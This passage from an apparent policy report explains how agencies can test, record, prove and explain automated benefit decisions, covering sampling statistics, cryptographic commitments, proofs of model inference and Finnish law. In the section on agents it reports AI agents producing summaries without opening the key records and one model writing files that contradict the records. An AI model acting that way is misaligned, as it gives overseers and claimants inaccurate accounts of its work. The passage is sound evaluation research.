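Related methods search for gaps in the rules themselves. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of a 20 per cent tax rate, with exceptions of 10 per cent for households earning up to $10,000 and 15 per cent for those with at least three children. These rules give two rates for a poor household with three children. The tool described in the paper, also called CUTECat, runs the program on one invented household and records the conditions that determined the result. It then reverses a condition, calculates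 a household that fits the new set, and repeats until it has tried every route through the program, so it reaches the poor household with three children even if nobody thought of that case.

The testing tool CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases for the French rules on rental housing benefits in 6 hours and 37 minutes. It found one real conflict between rules, which concerned people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. A researcher had already noticed this conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it, but they thought the case unlikely and did not say which rule applied. Goutagny and colleagues also planted errors in 20 copies of a simplified version of the housing benefits program, and the tool found all of them.

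The planted errors all left cases with no rule or with conflicting rules, which are the faults the tool checks for. It would not detect clear but wrong answers, such as incorrect payments. Lawyers would have to find those, and they could not work through 186,390 cases by hand.

A proof also depends on the specification. If the specification counts wages in the wrong month, the proof guarantees that the software will apply the wrong rule every time. A proof about code also cannot show that a payroll record belongs to the right person.

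### How many correct cases are enough

Invented cases help testers find faults but do not show how often the software will be wrong. To estimate that, the agency needs a random sample of real cases, and somebody has to work out the right answer to each from payslips and the statute.

Suppose the reviewers check n cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, the reviewers need that chance to be at most 0.05. They must therefore check at least 299 cases, since 0.99^298 is just above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is about 0.0495.

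| Random sample with no errors | Error rate it supports | Wrong decisions this still allows, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | Below 2 per cent | Up to 2,000 |
| 299 | Below 1 per cent | Up to 1,000 |
| 598 | Below 0.5 per cent | Up to 500 |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1 per cent | Up to 100 |

A rough shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size. The agency's present software, with its 2 per cent error rate, would almost certainly fail the 299-case test. Reviewers would expect about six errors, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 420. If they find an error and fix it, they need to draw a new sample, because the fix does not make the old sample count as error-free.

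Even a large sample can miss a rare bug. If a fault affects 20 of the 100,000 cases, a sample of 299 has only about a 6 per cent chance of including one. A case invented to trigger the fault would reveal it immediately, so the agency needs both kinds of test. The arithmetic also holds only if future cases resemble the sample, so last year's files are of little use for predicting what will happen if a large payroll company changes its format in April.

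### Running alongside officials

In a parallel run, officials decide current cases as usual while the software processes the same cases, but its decisions have no effect. The officials should not see the software's answers, because these might influence their own. The run tests the software on new data, and reviewers can focus on the cases where it and the officials disagree.

In a hypothetical example, the software and the agency's officials decide the same 5,000 cases, and their results differ in 150. A senior lawyer finds that the software was wrong in 90 of these, the official was wrong in 50, and the law was unclear in 10. The agency can then fix the software, discuss the officials' mistakes with them, and ask the people who wrote the specification about the 10 unclear cases.

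Matching results can both be wrong if both sides relied on the same incorrect payroll record. Reviewers should therefore also check some of the 4,850 cases in which the results matched. If they check 299 and find no errors, the rest could still contain about 48 shared errors.

A parallel run also cannot show what happens when the decisions are real. No warning letters go out, so the agency cannot learn whether claimants understand them or whether the phone line can handle the calls. It could find out by launching with a small number of claimants and continuing their payments while it checks.

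### Errors in small groups

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 299 will include about three of its members. Even if all three decisions are correct, the group's true error rate could be as high as 63 per cent at the same level of confidence. To support a claim that the group's rate is below 1 per cent, testers need a separate sample of about 299 of its cases, nearly a third of the 1,000 it produces each year.

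Comparing error rates between groups takes even more cases. Suppose the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases in one group and 4 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, reviewers would need about 1,140 cases from each group, which is more than the small group has in a year. A report of "no significant difference" may mean only that the sample was too small.

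The agency must also choose which error rate to compare. Two groups might each have 10,000 people entitled to the benefit, of whom 100 wrongly lose it. An entitled person in either group then has a 1 per cent risk of wrongly losing the benefit. But if the software stops 1,000 payments in the first group and 200 in the second, 10 per cent of the first group's stops are wrong and 50 per cent of the second's. The first measure seems more important to claimants, while the agency can use the second to judge how far to trust a decision to stop a payment. The agency should report both, since otherwise it might choose the more flattering one.

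### When a person takes over, and when everything stops

Front-line staff often notice when something looks odd. A clerk who had to stop 1,500 payments because of one payroll company's file would probably phone the company. Caetano and colleagues warn that automation removes this common sense, which organisations had relied on without writing it down.

The agency has to replace it with explicit conditions. It might send a case to an official if the payroll record matches on name but not on reference number, or if the claimant reports special circumstances during the notice period. It might suspend all stops linked to a payroll company if their number reaches three times the usual level. Programmers can also write assertions into the code. These are statements that should always be true, and the program halts if one is false.

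These safeguards need testing as well. Before launch, somebody should feed the system a faulty payroll file and confirm that it halts. The agency should also name the person who can restart it, and say what that person must check first.

### What changes with learned models

Kroll and colleagues note that the source code of a learned model shows only how the model learns, not the rule it has learned. The specification therefore has to set targets, such as the highest acceptable error rate overall and for each group, and list the data the model may use.

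Testers measure these rates on cases that the developers kept out of the training data, preferably more recent ones. The right answers can be hard to know. A bank sees whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. A model that predicts fraud has a similar problem if officials investigated only people who already looked suspicious. High accuracy on such data may mean mainly that the model has copied past choices.

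Proof is still useful here because the model is often used together with written rules. Even if nobody can prove anything useful about the score, the agency could prove that its software never stops a payment unless the score is above 0.8 and the notice period is complete. Retraining the model on new data produces a different model, so the earlier error rates may no longer apply.

### Language models and agents

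Testing becomes harder still if the agency uses a language model, a learned model that reads and writes text. Nobody can list all the texts it might receive, and it may give different answers to the same question. The supplier may also change it without telling anyone.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, in which an exemption can lift a requirement and something else can override the exemption. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 questions correctly on one set of rules. The researchers repeated the seven failed questions ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, this supports a success rate below 4.19 per cent on those questions. Every error in that round denied something to an applicant who qualified.

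By April, most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-5.4's score on another set had likewise risen from 96.6 to 100 per cent. An agency that had approved the March version would by then have been using a system it had not tested. These changes were improvements, and newer models may do better still, but the next change could make results worse.

Simpson and colleagues propose having a language model write the rules as code, which people test before ordinary software applies it. Their company sells such a system, so they have an interest in the comparison. Still, the idea has a clear advantage because the code stays the same until somebody changes it, which lets people use all the methods for written rules again.

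Evidence on how well models write such code is already dated. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes experiments with GPT-4o on American food and health benefits. It found that models did better when the policy logic was simple, and that people had to review the results. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test in which 88.8 per cent of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, which means only that it followed the programming language's grammar. Today's models are much stronger, but somebody still has to compare their code with the statute.

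An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as opening files, searching databases and sending letters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They repeated tasks, reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

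The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. At 90 per cent success the score is 0.64, and at 50 per cent it is 0. The score separates an agent that always mishandles the same kind of claim from one that gets the same claim right on some runs and wrong on others. Testers can identify the kind of claim the first agent mishandles and send it to an official.

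Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophic actions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends examining everything an agent did, not only its final result. An agent might decide a benefit claim correctly after sending the claimant's file to the wrong employer. The review also notes that whether an agent appears ready for use can depend on which tasks are tested and who or what judges the results.

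Public bodies can run some of these tests on their own records. In *Read and Ignore* (November 2026), Kozachek and Srivastava published a method for doing so before buying an agent. They built four sets of files, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plans, containing problems with correct solutions that testers could check. They ran ten language models, mostly small or older ones, 2,400 times. When asked for a summary of the files, the agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs but opened the main records in only half. A tester who checked only whether a summary existed would have missed the unopened records.

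More capable agents can create a different problem. When Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a real problem in 87 per cent of its runs, far more than the other models. In 35 per cent of runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. The files changed only when the agent changed them, so the test provides little evidence of how agents respond to new events, such as a claimant's reply.

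An agency could also check each action against rules before it takes effect. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examines how hard it is to decide which parts of a rule ordinary code can check and which need judgement. If a rule requires disclosure of "material" conflicts of interest, code can check that a disclosure mentions a conflict but not whether the conflict is material. If that question were left to code, the agency would approve documents that nobody had properly assessed. This mistake is more likely in long rules. If a system assigns each part correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it assigns every part of a ten-part rule correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

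The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, in *The ADM moment* (2026), argues that laws which check AI systems when they enter the market cannot properly capture agents, whereas privacy law applies each time a system processes personal data. Regardless of that legal argument, an approval based on testing covers only the model version, instructions and tools that the agency tested. The agency should keep all three unchanged where it can and repeat the tests when any of them changes. If the supplier will not promise to keep the model unchanged, staff could run a fixed set of test cases every morning and hold that day's decisions if the results get worse.

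## What records, proofs and explanations can show after a decision

Suppose the agency's software stops a claimant's benefit in April because her payroll record shows earnings of 1,040 and the limit is 1,000. She had earned 940. Her employer corrects the record in May, and in June she asks the agency to review the decision. By then the tax office's database shows 940, the agency has updated its software twice, and the official who approved the April version has left. A reviewer examining the current system would find no reason why the payment stopped.

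The reviewer needs things that the agency must have saved at the time:

- the inputs as they stood in April, including the wrong 1,040;
- the version of the rule or model then in force;
- the output, and the date it took effect;
- the reasons the agency gave, in the words of the letter it sent;
- anything a person did to the case, such as matching a record by hand;
- the records of how people designed, tested and approved the software.

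Software can log most of this automatically, but the design records are harder to get because people have to write them and may not realise anyone will want them.

### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if the organisation keeps the records that others need to assess individual decisions and the process as a whole. They divide a process built around a learned model into four stages and twelve steps. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the benefit agency.

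| Stage | Steps | What the agency would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why it wanted to automate, whom it thought might be harmed, what the supplier promised |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from, which options the developers rejected, how the model did in tests |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The version in force, each case's inputs and output, what happened to the claimant next |
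| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who checked what, what they found, what the agency released and to whom |

Some of these records are available only if the buyer of a system secures a right to them before signing the contract. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies because an outside supplier held the intellectual property in the system. Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what happens in practice, since it often differs from the written procedure. The agency's manual might tell staff to phone the employer about every doubtful match, but only a log of the calls would show whether they did.

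Much research tries to explain how models reach their outputs. Cobbe and colleagues think this is too narrow, for three main reasons. First, problems often start outside the model, in its purpose or the assumptions behind it, so even a perfect explanation of the benefit software would show only that it correctly found 1,040 to be more than 1,000. Second, explanations leave the people affected to find mistakes, though they usually have no choice about being subject to the system and little interest in how it works. Third, focusing on models can distract organisations from recording anything else.

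Their alternative comes from English administrative law, which has long dealt with decision makers whose minds nobody can inspect. A judge may ask whether an official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. For a learned model, the judge could look at the factors its designers selected, the training data and the inputs in the case, without understanding how the model works internally.

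This works less well for indirect discrimination. A list of inputs would show that the model used postcodes, but not whether postcodes stood in for ethnicity. Somebody would have to test the model to find out. Cobbe and colleagues accept that tools for interpreting models can contribute to the records.

Cobbe and colleagues also warn against keeping everything. Irrelevant logs can overwhelm reviewers, and detailed records about benefit claimants are dangerous if they leak or if the police take an interest in them. Records should therefore be relevant to the people who will ask for an account, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. These tests are sensible, but an agency has to apply them before it knows what will go wrong, and it may be tempted to judge embarrassing records disproportionate. Letting an outside auditor help choose would be safer. Cobbe and colleagues propose a framework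 but do not test it, and they say that putting it into practice needs more research.

### Sealing the rule in advance

Records are of little use if an agency can rewrite them. It could change its rule after a complaint and backdate the new file. Publishing the rule beforehand would prevent this, but Kroll and colleagues note that some rules have to stay secret. If a tax authority announced which features of a return trigger an audit, tax cheats would avoid those features. Even when a rule is published, a claimant can't tell from it whether the agency applied that rule to her.

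Kroll and colleagues want an agency to be able to prove procedural regularity, meaning that it decided every case by the same rule. The agency must have recorded the rule before it knew whose cases would come up. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the random choices.

Their basic tool is the cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file changes the string unpredictably. To commit to a file m, the agency picks a long random key k and publishes

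c = H(k, m)

where H is the hash function. The string c does not reveal the file. When the agency later discloses k and m, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives c. Finding a different file and key that give the same c is beyond any practical amount of computing, so the agency cannot swap the file.

The key matters most when there are few possible files. If the agency committed to the word "stop" without a key, a neighbour could hash "stop" and "continue" and see which hash matched the commitment.

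Commitments could also help people check whether the software in use is the software that was approved. Many American jurisdictions require certified software in voting machines, but according to Kroll and colleagues, officials have often installed updated, uncertified versions under pressure to fix bugs or add features. If the certifying body had published a commitment to the version it tested, anyone with the installed file and the key could have detected the difference.

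An agency can still cheat by committing to meaningless data or by losing the key. Observers would find out only when they asked the agency to reveal what it had committed to. A court could then presume that the contents were unfavorable to the agency, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

### Proving a result without showing the rule

A zero-knowledge proof avoids that problem by convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or not, shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.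 After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but still does not know which one is red.

Kroll and colleagues apply the same idea to decisions. The agency makes separate commitments to its rule, the inputs in a case and the outcome. It then proves that applying the rule to the inputs gives the outcome, without revealing any of the three. It can prove other things about the rule in the same way, for example that the outcome would have been the same if the claimant's recorded sex had been different.

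For the benefit that stopped in April, the procedure could go like this:

1. In March, the agency publishes commitment A to the version of its software that it will use from April, in an official journal where nobody can alter the date.
2. In April, it receives the payroll record and makes commitment B to the claimant's inputs, including the 1,040.
3. The software stops her benefit, and the agency makes commitment C to that outcome.
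4. The agency generates a proof that A, applied to B, gives C. It adds the proof and the three commitments to a public log.
5. It sends her a letter with the keys to B and C, so that she can open her own envelopes and nobody else's.
6. Her adviser runs a free program that checks the proof, and confirms that A is the commitment from March and appears in every other entry for April.
7. If she appeals, the tribunal can order the agency to open A and compare the rule with the statute.

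She learns, without seeing anyone else's earnings, that the agency applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. She also sees the 1,040 figure, which is probably the most useful thing in the envelope, and which the agency could have given her in an ordinary letter.

Much of the cryptography is unnecessary for a rule this simple, because the earnings limit is public and she can compare her earnings with it herself. The proof becomes worthwhile when the agency has a good reason to hide its rule, as with a score for detecting fraud.

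### Random choices that people can check

Suppose the agency also picks 1 per cent of claimants each year and asks them for payslips. A claimant may suspect that an official picked her out of spite. Showing her the selection program would not rule this out, because an official could run it repeatedly until it selected her. If each run selects 1 per cent of claimants at random, she has a 95 per cent chance of being selected at least once in 300 runs.

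The remedy is to compute every random choice from one recorded starting value, called a seed, so that reviewers can repeat the selection. To prevent anyone from choosing a seed that gives the result they want, the agency could combine a secret value that it committed to months earlier, a public value that an outside body announces later, and the claimant's reference number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random values every few minutes for purposes like this. The agency cannot predict the public value or change its secret value after seeing it. It must also fix the reference numbers beforehand, or it could try different numbers until one gave the result it wanted.

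Kroll and colleagues apply this to the American diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. In the 2012 lottery, the government announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. A verifiable random seed would let a winner show that she was chosen by chance.

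It would not show that all the entries were genuine. An operator could add invented applicants and give any visas they won to his friends. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to rule out, and suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting. The benefit agency could do the opposite and leave an awkward decision out of the log. To detect that, somebody would have to compare the number of log entries with the number of letters sent.

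### A valid proof of a wrong decision

The proof in the April case is valid even though the decision is wrong. The proof shows only that the agency applied its announced rule to the inputs it had recorded. It cannot show that the rule was fair or lawful, or that the figure of 1,040 was correct.

An agency can sometimes still target somebody with a rule fixed in advance, because it knows its existing claimants and can write the rule to fit one of them. Kroll and colleagues note that a postcode, sex and month of birth may be enough to single out one person. The agency could prove that its rule ignores those details, or let an auditor read the rule in private, but both checks require somebody to know what to look for.

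The protocol still narrows the dispute. If the claimant's adviser has checked the proof, the tribunal does not need to spend time on whether the software malfunctioned or an official interfered with it, and can go straight to the payroll record and the law. The agency has to build in the commitments from the start, though, because a commitment made after a decision cannot prove what the system used to make it.

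### Proofs for learned models

The benefit rule compares two numbers, but a large learned model performs billions of calculations for each answer, and the agency would have to prove all of them.

The method relies on polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The proving software writes the calculation as a set of equations and combines them into polynomials that match only if every step is correct. A checker can then test the calculation without repeating it, by comparing the polynomials at one point chosen at random from p possibilities. Two different polynomials of degree d, the highest power of x, can agree at no more than d points, so the chance of missing a mistake is at most d/p. With a degree of 1,000 and 2^124 possible points, that chance is less than 1 in 2^114.

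Producing the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) from a model with 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The estimate multiplies the 803 seconds that a system called zkLLM needed for one pass through the model by the 2,000 tokens. *DiFR* reasonably called such proofs impractical for production use.

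Within a year, two systems had greatly reduced the computation these proofs required. The AI company Anthropic and university researchers built one of them, FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way to confirm that a response came from the promised model rather than a cheaper substitute. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that covers a whole answer at once, including every generated token.

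| System | Parameters | Tokens proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use for each token | One batch of 24 prompts, each of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |

Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but not the same kind, so better hardware accounts for some of the progress. The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a passage of text, according to Solberg, while an optional setting checks every token of an answer less strictly. Proving remains slow without a graphics processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on 32 processor threads.

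A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times. Even so, proofs can cost little. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. If the benefit agency used a language model for its 100,000 decisions, and each needed about that many tokens, the proofs would cost $6,400 a year and occupy one processor for 107 days. A company answering millions of questions an hour would find the overhead much harder to bear.

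Price is no longer the main obstacle for an agency, but others remain. Sable works only with a version of the model that uses whole numbers throughout. On one set of texts, that version's most likely next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two standard sets of questions, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An agency would have to test the whole-number version, since that version makes its decisions. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. The proofs suit models whose weights are already public, and auditors who can handle a file of 135 megabytes or more.

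FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 19 megabytes, and a computer can check one in 17 seconds. Its developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol is sound. Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

Some methods need less computation and check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the model's intermediate values, then reveals the few the checker asks for. This took milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers, and its tests included one run of a model with 70 billion parameters.

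Spot checks protect an agency better than they protect an individual claimant. Suppose each check has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a substituted model. A supplier who substitutes the model in 100 decisions has a 99.4 per cent chance of being caught, but one who does so in a single decision has only a 5 per cent chance.

Even a complete proof covers only the model's output for a given text. It would help an agency detect unannounced changes by its supplier, because new weights would no longer match the commitment. It would not show that the text contained the right claimant's file or that the answer was correct. How developers trained the model is a separate question that researchers are also working on, for instance in *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

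### Running the decision again

Reviewers can also replay a decision by running the saved inputs through the saved version of the system and checking whether the result matches the original. For the earnings rule, any difference points to a missing record, a fault or tampering.

Language models are less predictable. They usually choose each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so two runs can differ by design. Recording the seed makes those random choices repeatable. Rounding is a subtler cause of differences, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A busy server groups requests differently from moment to moment, which changes that order. Solberg points out that if such a difference alters one token, it can alter every token after it.

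Sable's whole-number arithmetic removes this problem, and operators can also force ordinary software to add in a fixed order. Otherwise, reviewers can look for an approximate match. Solberg describes one such method, TOPLOC, which stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. A reviewer with the same model can later test whether the fingerprint is close enough to be genuine.

If the agency saved no random seed, reviewers can still run the case many times. Suppose 60 of 100 runs stop the benefit and 40 continue it. The logged decision may be genuine, but whether the claimant lost her money depended heavily on chance, and she has a strong argument that a person should decide her case. Setting the model to choose the most likely token every time would make its answers repeatable, but it would not improve the basis for them.

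Kroll and colleagues describe the reverse problem using a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that he lied, because tails sometimes comes up. Similarly, an official who altered an outcome could claim that the model had produced a rare result. Only a recorded random seed or a proof could show whether he was telling the truth.

Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that a decision was right. Simpson and colleagues found that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

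All this assumes the old version still exists. A supplier who hosts the model may withdraw it within a year or two, and a benefit appeal can take longer. The agency could require the supplier by contract to keep each version until the time for appeals has passed, or it could use a model whose weights it can store itself.

### What would have changed the outcome

Most claimants will get an explanation and will never check a proof or replay a model. One popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "Had your recorded earnings been 40 lower, your benefit would have continued." Software finds it by searching for the inputs x′ that are closest to the claimant's real inputs x but give the outcome she wanted.

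Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, asks which faulty decisions counterfactual explanations help people to detect. Huang defines contestability as giving people enough information on which to base a demand that the decision be revoked. Recourse, by contrast, is about what someone could do to get a better result next time, such as earning 40 less.

For the benefit agency, the answer depends on the error:

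- **A wrong payroll record.** The claimant knows that the limit is 1,000, so she can work out that the agency recorded 1,040, and she can object.
- **A limit coded 100 too low.** The explanation would give 140 instead of 40. Somebody who knew both the limit and her recorded earnings would notice.
- **The wrong month.** If the software counts wages in a different month from the statute, the explanation is true but useless to anyone who does not know the law.
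- **Unequal treatment.** An explanation of one case cannot show that the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

Learned models create a further difficulty, because many different changes may reverse the outcome. Suppose a fraud model starts from a score of 0.40, adds 0.10 for each change of address and 0.06 for each late earnings report, and stops the benefit above 0.8. A claimant with three of each scores 0.88. She would have kept her benefit with one fewer change of address (0.78) or two fewer late reports (0.76).

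Both explanations are accurate, and which one counts as closest depends on how the programmer weighs a change of address against a late report. If the letter mentions late reports, the claimant may blame herself. If it mentions addresses, she might reply that she had been moving between shelters to escape a violent partner, and ask whether the agency should count that against anybody. An agency that wants to avoid this argument can choose the late-report explanation without lying. The agency should therefore give her several explanations or list the facts that raised her score.

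### When explanations disagree

Whoever lists those facts also has the problem of deciding how much each one contributed. Suppose another model gives a score of 0.45 to people with a clean record, and 0.85 to people who have recently moved house, sent a late report, or both. A claimant who has done both loses her benefit because of her score, and three reasonable methods of explaining the score give different accounts of why.

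| Method | Moving house | Late report |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each fact from her case in turn | 0 | 0 |
| Add each fact to a clean record | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Add both facts, in either order, and average the results | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The methods give different results because the effect of one fact depends on the other, which a single number per fact can't show. Shapley values, a widely used method, average each fact's effect over every possible order. Some other tools fit a simpler model to random variations on the case, so they may give the same person different explanations on different days.

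An explanation like this can also mislead somebody about the model. Suppose the claimant proves that her report was on time and that the agency lost it. The averaged figures attribute 0.2 of her score to the late report, so she expects the score to fall to 0.65 and her benefit to resume. But the model would still give her 0.85, because she has moved house.

When an agency asks a language model to explain a decision the model made, the model produces more text. That text may sound convincing, but it is not a record of the calculation that led to the decision.

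Someone contesting a decision should therefore treat an explanation as a lead to follow up. It is more reliable to ask the agency to correct the disputed fact, run the version of the system that was in force at the time, and disclose the result. In this case the result would still be 0.85, and the claimant would know that she also had to challenge the use of her change of address.

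## How laws assign human duties before and after the decision

The claimant who moved house can learn what correcting her late report would change only if the agency kept the old version of its software and has to run it again for her. The law determines whether the agency must do this. Most laws on automated decisions give people rights after the decision, usually to a notice and a review by a human. They vary much more in what they require before the software decides its first case. Finland's legislation is unusually detailed about both stages.

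### Which cases Finnish software may decide

Finland passed two acts on automated decisions by public authorities in March 2023, and both took effect on 1 May. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023) amends the Administrative Procedure Act and limits which cases an authority may automate. *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023) amends the Information Management Act and lists what the authority's staff must do. According to Finnish Customs, authorities that already automated decisions had until 31 October 2024 to comply.

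At PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, software drafts some decisions for the officer handling the case. Those decisions do not count as automated, so the rules do not apply to them.

An authority may decide a case automatically only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. Suppose a statute let a benefit agency ignore back pay if counting it would cause hardship. An official could decide whether the claimant faced hardship and record the answer, and the software could then do the arithmetic and issue the decision. The decision would still be automated, because nobody approved the final result.

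When Finland's government proposed the law, it described two kinds of cases suitable for automated decisions, according to *Automated decision-making* (2024), a decision by the KEHA Centre, an agency that serves the country's employment offices. In the first kind, the outcome follows clearly from the law and the facts. In the second, the law leaves room for interpretation, but the authority has a settled practice of deciding cases with certain features the same way.

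Relying on settled practice is riskier because a settled practice can still be wrong. It also resembles following a fixed policy, which English courts call fettering a discretion. If the benefit agency had always counted back pay in the month it arrived, it could automate every such case, and the payment to the woman who had borrowed money for food might stop before an official looked at her case.

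The software must follow "processing rules", defined in the Information Management Act as rules a natural person wrote in advance to guide automatic processing. That seems to leave little room for a learned model to decide. The KEHA Centre uses only rule-based logic and no probabilistic reasoning, and Traficom, the transport and communications agency, does not use learned models for automated decisions either. Finland's experience will therefore be less useful to an agency that wants to stop payments because of a fraud score.

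### What officials must do before launch

The Information Management Act requires an authority to:

1. record which people are responsible for which duties;
2. write down the processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how the procedure avoids discrimination, investigates each case, hears the person and gives reasons;
3. have somebody check that each document is lawful, and record who approved it and when;
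4. check that the working procedure matches the documents, and name the person responsible for this;
5. use technical measures, chosen after a risk assessment, to keep the data current and correct;
6. make a deployment decision, the official act that puts the procedure into use, and publish it online.

The deployment decision must give reasons and the legal provisions applied, list the supporting documents, and state the planned start date, who made the decision and whom to contact. Staff must repeat the check in step 4 when they change a procedure already in use. They need a new deployment decision if the change requires reconsidering whether the legal conditions are met. Changing the earnings limit after an annual uprating probably would not require one, but using a new source of wage data might.

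These steps assign responsibility more precisely than they define good testing. The act sets no minimum number of test cases and no maximum error rate, so an agency could claim to have checked that its software matched the documents whether it had tried a few dozen old files or proved the match mathematically. The person responsible for quality has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### One deployment decision

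The KEHA Centre's decision of 14 October 2024 covers employment statements, which the authorities issue when somebody starts or ends a job search. The body that pays the person's unemployment benefit, either Kela (the national social insurance institution) or an unemployment fund, bases its own decision on the statement.

Some cases still go to an official, under criteria that the KEHA Centre draws up from a continuous risk analysis. For example, an official may handle a case if the information a jobseeker declared differs from other information the authorities hold. An official also reads any statement a jobseeker volunteers when the authorities give them a chance to be heard.

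A similar rule would have helped the claimant whose benefit stopped in April. If the agency had asked for her earnings, she would have declared 940, and the mismatch with the recorded 1,040 would have sent her case to an official before she lost any money.

The decision document names the head of unit who presented it and the director who approved it. According to the document, the KEHA Centre documented and tested the procedure thoroughly and appointed people responsible for quality and errors. The document lists the processing rules and quality documents but does not reproduce them, and it gives no test results or error rates. A reader can see who approved the software and on what legal grounds, but needs the supporting documents to judge whether the approval was justified.

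A person can dispute her own outcome, but nobody can appeal against the decision to deploy the system. This is a serious gap if many people suffer from the same fault.

### What people receive afterwards

A Finnish decision letter must state that the decision was automated and where to find the deployment decision. Finnish authorities normally have to name a person who can give further information, but the Administrative Procedure Act drops that requirement for automated decisions, so the claimant gets a web address instead of a name. This is odd, because the law requires names throughout the internal documents but not in the letter, where the claimant would look for one.

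An authority may automate a decision only if the person it concerns can ask for a correction of any part of it, free of charge. The authority that decided the case, or another under the same data controller, must handle the request and generally cannot automate the answer. The condition does not apply when the software grants a request that affects nobody else, which makes sense because a person who got everything she asked for has little to correct.

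The ban on automated answers has exceptions. A bill presented to Finland's parliament proposed letting software decide some requests for correction in tax and customs matters. Finnish Customs has since begun to automate some administrative reviews, though it does not automate sanctions.

Jobseekers have a less direct route for challenging employment statements. They cannot appeal against the statement itself, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it. They can also wait for the benefit payer's decision and appeal against that, first to the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and then to the Insurance Court. A jobseeker who needs the money for rent would be wise to ask for reconsideration first.

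The authority also has duties that do not depend on complaints. It must monitor whether its automated decisions are correct, and name somebody responsible for this and for handling errors. If staff find a fault that could affect outcomes, they must act without delay and record the fault, its effects and what they did about it. For example, if 200 successful appeals at the benefit agency were traced to one payroll company's file, a duty like this would require staff to fix the procedure and document whom else the file had affected. Separate rules govern the correction of decisions already issued.

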